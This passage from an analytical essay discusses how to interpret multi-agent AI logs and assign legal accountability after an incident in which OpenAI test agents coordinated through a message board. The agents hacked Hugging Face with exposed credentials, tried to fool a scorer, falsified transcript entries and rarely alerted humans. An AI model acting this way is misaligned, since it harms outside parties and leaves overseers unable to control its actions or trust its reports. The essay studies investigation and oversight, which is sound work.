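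*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find out why teams of agents fail. A model reads the log and guesses which step went wrong. The software then rewrites the lead agent's plan or one of its messages at that step, keeps everything before that point, and runs the team again from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes with one system of agents, depending on the tasks, and 49% with another system on maths problems.

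The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the guesses and left the rest open. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. In one log, the lead agent told another agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the other agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have helped, so the failure may not have a single cause.

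DoVer tests explanations of failure, not claims about aims, and Ma and colleagues left out systems whose agents act independently at the same time, as the agents on the board did. But an experimenter could make similar changes to a larger group. If the experimenter removed a coordinator and other agents picked up its unfinished work, that would be evidence of a plan that did not depend on one agent. The evidence would be stronger if they continued from where the coordinator had stopped than if they started again, because copies of one model often have the same idea separately. Cutting off communication between the agents would show how much each would do alone.

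Something like the removal of coordinators happened by accident. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack had finished their runs, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But many other agents' runs had ended at the same time, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack had produced little that helped to fool the scorer. Any of these three things could explain the fall. One could partly separate them by measuring how much each remaining agent did before and after those runs ended.

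Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. If the group still wanted information about the scorer, it should then have looked for it elsewhere. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover events only through that day.

The resets of the agents' computing environments may be more useful. A reset took an agent's memory back to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. If agents read the board after a reset and went back to their assigned jobs, that would suggest the board held a plan the agents had forgotten. The agents tried to trigger resets and apparently failed, so the timing probably didn't depend on what they were doing. This makes resets more like an experiment than most events in the log.

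The investigators could not properly rerun the incident because they had no way to query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Wijk and colleagues write that, without more experiments, it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

Smaller experiments could still help. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) studies groups of agents that all have the same model and instructions, so any structure in their behaviour must come from what they learn about one another, not from different preferences. A similar experiment could give some groups full access to a message board, let others read but not write, and keep the rest isolated.

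Asking the agents would be easier. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that people can study groups of language-model agents directly, by reading what they write and asking them questions. The agents' answers could suggest which changes to try. But an answer is only another description of the group, and PHASEONE10841, which started the board, was wrong about how the "collective" had formed.

### Comparing independent summaries

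An easier test is to give one log to several models from different developers and see whether they name the same aim. The instructions should ask what happened, without mentioning goals or strategies, and the log should be divided differently for each model. Agreement would be weak evidence, since the models have all learned from similar human stories and may share a tendency to turn events into stories. If half of them write that the agents wanted solutions and half that they wanted information about the scorer, readers shouldn't rely on either account.

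Disagreement does not always mean that someone is wrong. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her behaviour well, but they differ on some important occasions, when sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones. If neither can improve by studying these failures, Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. The same could be true of the board, but only if both interpretations had produced predictions that were about equally accurate.

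The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack provide only a rough version of this comparison, because they differ in evidence as well as interpretation. Transect's repeated labels all came from one model, so they don't show whether other models would agree.

### Logs of agents that never met

An investigator could also test the summariser on agents that never formed a group. OpenAI's test involved many thousands of agents that never came across the board. The investigator could present 1,200 of their transcripts as the log of one system and use the same instructions as for the real system. If the summary describes a shared aim, it describes something that cannot be there, except in the sense that many agents had similar tasks.

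One trial wouldn't be enough. Suppose a summariser reads the logs of 100 groups that really did pursue a shared aim and 100 invented groups. If it reports a shared aim for 90 of the real groups and 60 of the invented ones, someone who had thought a group equally likely to be real or invented should be only 60% confident that a reported aim is real. If it instead reports one for just 5 of the invented groups, they should be about 95% confident.

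Transcripts without any messages might be too easy to recognise. A harder version would mix agents from different teams, so that every transcript mentions teammates who are missing from the set. This resembles Riedl's shuffles, which keep each agent's habits but break its connection to the others. Riedl used them to check a numerical score, and nobody seems to have published a similar check of an AI summariser. A company could do one with transcripts it already has, without any reruns or access to the model that caused the incident.

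## What follows for holding someone accountable?

To hold someone accountable for harm, people need to find out who acted, what caused the harm, what those involved knew or intended, and who could have prevented it. An account of a multi-agent log can help with each of these, but the log records what AI agents did, and the people who might be to blame hardly appear in it. The evidence about who decided to build, test and connect the agents is mostly in emails, meetings and people's memories.

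### Nobody can sue a message board

AI agents are not legal persons. They own nothing, so they can't pay compensation, and no court can fine or imprison them. Only the people and companies that built, ran or used the agents can be held accountable for the harm.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. In the 2024 case that followed, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

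A company can be a defendant because the law treats it as a person, with its own property and officers who have to respond to a court. The 1,200 agents on the message board had no such status. Even if they formed a group agent with its own aim, someone else would have to be held accountable for what it did.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. But someone can be at fault without having foreseen the exact form of the harm. A kennel owner who leaves the gate open is at fault even without knowing which dog will get out or whom it will bite. Similarly, OpenAI did not have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to check whether the agents it meant to isolate actually were.

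### What each kind of account leaves out

"A swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face" is true, but it leaves out the company that ran them and 38148c, the agent that found the credentials. No one can punish 38148c, but its transcript also raises the question of who left those credentials exposed on the internet.

An agent-by-agent account would include 38148c but could still omit the faults in how OpenAI set up and supervised the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally limit hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. That makes sense in a test of hacking skill, but the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Few agents considered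 alerting a human, and one that did wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some of these agents thought it wasn't their task, some told the message board instead, and some saw no easy way to do it.

The events before the attack matter even more for deciding who could have prevented it. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store on 26 June, and its transcript shows that agents were already leaving one another messages there. On 4 July agents used the store so heavily that it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some tests and fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. It switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and approved restarting experiments on 7 July, and the main message board appeared on 8 July.

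Even a good summary of the agents' transcripts can't settle whether whoever approved the restart knew that agents had been communicating through the store, or only that they had gained administrator access. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but this doesn't show when anyone at the company found out.

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. This test might clear every agent, because if one had not acted, another probably would have acted in its place. The test is more useful when applied to the company's choices, such as letting the agents share a software store. A description of how the agents were connected is therefore better evidence about how the harm could have been prevented than a list of their actions or a claim about what the board wanted.

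In the sales example, too, the log may not show who wrote the set-up note, gave C access to old files or instructed A.

### When a company knows what no employee knows

Courts have long dealt with group states of mind, because companies commit offences that require knowledge or intent. In US federal law, a company is usually criminally liable if an employee commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule requires a guilty employee, but there is no sign that any human at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face break-in.

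In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court went further and approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that from a Boston branch by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than the limit. The bank filed no reports, and the jury convicted it on 31 counts. Under the instruction, if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew all three. The appeals court reasoned that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

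Critics of this "collective knowledge" doctrine object that combining what several innocent people knew does not establish guilt. In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that later readers had read too much into the case, since there was also evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning its duties. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not pool what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

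The critics have a good point about intent. Pooling knowledge may show that a company had the facts it needed to act, but it doesn't show that anyone chose to break the law. Even in the bank's case, the prosecution had to prove separately that the bank acted wilfully.

Suppose that one OpenAI employee knew about the message boards in May, another knew how the store worked, and a third approved the restart. Under the doctrine, a prosecutor might say that OpenAI knew its agents could communicate when it restarted the tests. An AI system that read all the company's messages could easily write the same sentence, and it might be legally true. But it would hide that the three employees had not told one another what they knew, which is the failure that most needs fixing. A fair summary would state who knew which part, and when.

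It is also unclear whether anything an AI agent "knew" counts as OpenAI's knowledge. Many agents wrote during the attack that it was out of scope. If that counts, the company knew about the attack while it was happening, but if only employees' knowledge counts, it found out more than a week later.

In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that jurors should infer a company's state of mind as they would a person's, by looking at its conduct and circumstances as a whole. He proposes this as an alternative to searching for a guilty employee or adding up what employees know. He draws on research showing that people readily think of organised groups as having mental states. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that the law should treat the algorithms a company uses as part of its mind, so that a company can't avoid liability by replacing employees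 with software.

Treating AI agents' plans as the company's own would avoid the absurd result that a company becomes less responsible as it automates more of its work. But people readily see motives even in moving triangles, so the ease of inferring a motive is a poor reason to trust the inference. Diamantis's better argument rests on the purposes of criminal law, such as deterring companies from causing harm. The Hugging Face attack would still be a hard case for him. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they thought OpenAI was using, so it would be odd to treat their plan as OpenAI's own.

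A negligence claim avoids most of these problems. The person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove what the company or the board wanted.

### Summaries in court

Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently. The party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties, and judges can exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative.

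Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram that a lawyer uses to help jurors follow the testimony. These aids are not evidence, and jurors normally can't take them into the jury room.

The difference between these rules matters for summaries of agent logs. "Of 30 sampled agents, 9 received work that traced back to PHASEONE" reports what is in the log, so it could go into a Rule 1006 summary. "The board wanted to understand the scorer" is an interpretation. A lawyer could argue for it, or an expert witness could offer it as an opinion and be questioned about it. Admitting it in a neutral summary would be risky, because jurors might mistake it for part of the log.

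The person who prepared a summary can usually explain it in court, but nobody can cross-examine an AI summariser in the same way. A proposed Rule 707 is meant to address this by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet them. Those standards require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. GPT-5.6 Sol found the faulty step in only 7 of 28 long logs, so an opposing lawyer could cite that result to question any causal claim in its summaries.

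Rule 707 is not in force. The committee responsible for it published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if the rule passes every remaining stage, it can't take effect before December 2027. Until then, judges have to apply the existing rules, including Rule 702 when an expert relies on an AI system's analysis.

The opposing side could also challenge the log itself. Anyone who offers it as evidence has to show that it is what they claim, and in this case the agents had falsified entries in 96 transcripts. The hearsay rule would do little to keep out unreliable messages, because it covers statements by people, and courts have generally not applied it to a machine's own output.

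### Keeping the log and reporting the incident

These rules help only if someone kept the log. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify that a log must include agents' written reasoning or their messages to one another, so a company could comply and still lack the best evidence of why its agents did something.

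Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Providers must investigate the incident, and until they have informed the authorities, they must not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This last duty matters especially for agents, because testing a claim about what they were trying to do may require running the same model again.

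These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The incident duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably take effect on the same dates.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers an internal test that mostly involved an unreleased model.

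### The company that supplied the log

OpenAI held most of the evidence about the attack and was the company with the most to lose from it. In July, METR had said what investigators of such incidents need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues' terms met some of these needs.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
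|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | A nearly complete set, on their third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. None of the seven was about what managers knew or approved. The investigators' report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's responsibility for them.

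OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 quotations from agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so they paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the structure, emphasis and tone. They state at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

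OpenAI also controlled how well the investigators could read the log. Its safety filters at first interfered with the analysis agents, and it had to give the investigators a version of the model without them. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not have protected them if the model had lied, and that reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to side with the agents. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, would have reduced this conflict of interest without sending the transcripts to a competitor.

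Some readers objected to calling the result independent, because OpenAI could edit out information and could decline to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned how much had happened outside the agreed dates. One wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

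METR's defence is partly that it needs companies to keep giving investigators access. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware they might discourage companies from doing so, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and shared additional data at their request.

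This admission suggests where to look for bias. The investigators' wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI is more likely to have led them to soften their wording or leave things out than to make false claims about the agents. They could also check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts by tracing messages on the board to their authors, though this check relied on OpenAI's copy of the board.

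US law complicates the comparison with air crashes because it bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages. This separates finding out why a plane crashed from deciding who pays for it. If AI companies received similar protection, they might be more open with investigators, but the people they harmed would need another way to get the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

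Before the attack, METR had more restricted access to OpenAI. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In September, leaders of AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could follow the decisions that govern how a company builds and deploys models. METR and Redwood largely lacked this kind of evidence at OpenAI. Anthropic adds that the evaluators do not reduce its accountability, and that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, for this work,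 although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

In October, Anthropic also gave a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

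OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Some of the terms would matter a great deal after an incident:

- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.
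- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may be the only source on who knew what before an incident.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed.

The agreements also include some protections. Transluce will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An unredacted version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the findings from everyone above them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under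 terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself describes its six-week pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

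These arrangements are for assessing models and safeguards, so the terms might differ after a serious incident. Still, they could help establish responsibility if evaluators recorded a company's claims before anything went wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. If OpenAI had claimed on 7 July that its test agents could not communicate, an evaluator who checked might have found the problem before the attack. Even without a check, there would have been a clear record of the claim.

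### Investigating from outside

Transluce also investigates agents through the traces they leave on the public internet, which does not require a company's permission. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026 and includes accountability among its aims. One report describes agents that appear to have used aggressive methods to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. Another covers agents that used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a test question, in one case splitting their code across 42 web addresses.

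No developer controls the data for this work, but two of the five reports contain the entry "Model and operator unknown". The investigators could describe what the agents had done but could not say who should answer for it. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it announced the break-in.

### Before anyone relies on a summary to assign blame

A summary that could make someone lose money, a job or their reputation needs more support than one that helps a developer find a bug, and some of that support already exists.

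| What the summary should come with | Rules that help | Tools and practices that help |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to the log | Rule 1006 gives other parties access to the originals, but does not require links | Docent and Transect |
| The instructions and models used | Rule 702, if an expert relies on the summary; proposed Rule 707 would extend its standards | Docent's analysis plans |
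| Results from samples that people checked | The same rules, since a court may ask for an error rate | Dubois and colleagues' comparison of a scanner with their own labels |
| A second, independent account | No general requirement, though an opposing party can produce its own | Separate reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood |
| Access to the log for anyone it blames | Rule 1006, and the rules on sharing evidence before trial | Restricted access at a company's offices |

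Disclosing the instructions is probably the easiest improvement. A Docent analysis plan already records them, and Transluce calls the plan an "audit trail" for checking a report's claims. Someone blamed in the report could see that the model had searched for, say, password sharing but never for instructions that allowed it. They could then change the question and rerun the plan.

Reviewers who check samples should include some transcripts that the summary treats as unimportant, since they would find missing evidence in someone's favour there. They should also publish how many claims they checked and how many were wrong. If they say only that they "reviewed" the output, a court can't tell whether they read five claims or five hundred.

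A second account is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, and the two reports relied on much of the same data, so their agreement on the basic events is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. Their disagreement about the agents' goals is more informative, because people with access to the agents' reasoning could still reach different conclusions. It would be better to give the same log to another team that uses a different developer's model and writes its own instructions.

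Access for the accused may be the hardest to provide. In the Hugging Face case, the company most open to blame already had the log, and everyone else lacked it. But a company could also use a summary to blame one of its own engineers, or a customer whose system the agents had passed through. The engineer or customer would then need the transcripts, perhaps under a court order that protected trade secrets.

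The accused would also need some way to read the transcripts. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse some 1,300 of them, an expense few individuals could afford. A court might order the company to share its database of labelled entries, but that would mainly help the accused find what the company had already decided to look for. A fair hearing might therefore require the company to pay for the accused's own searches.
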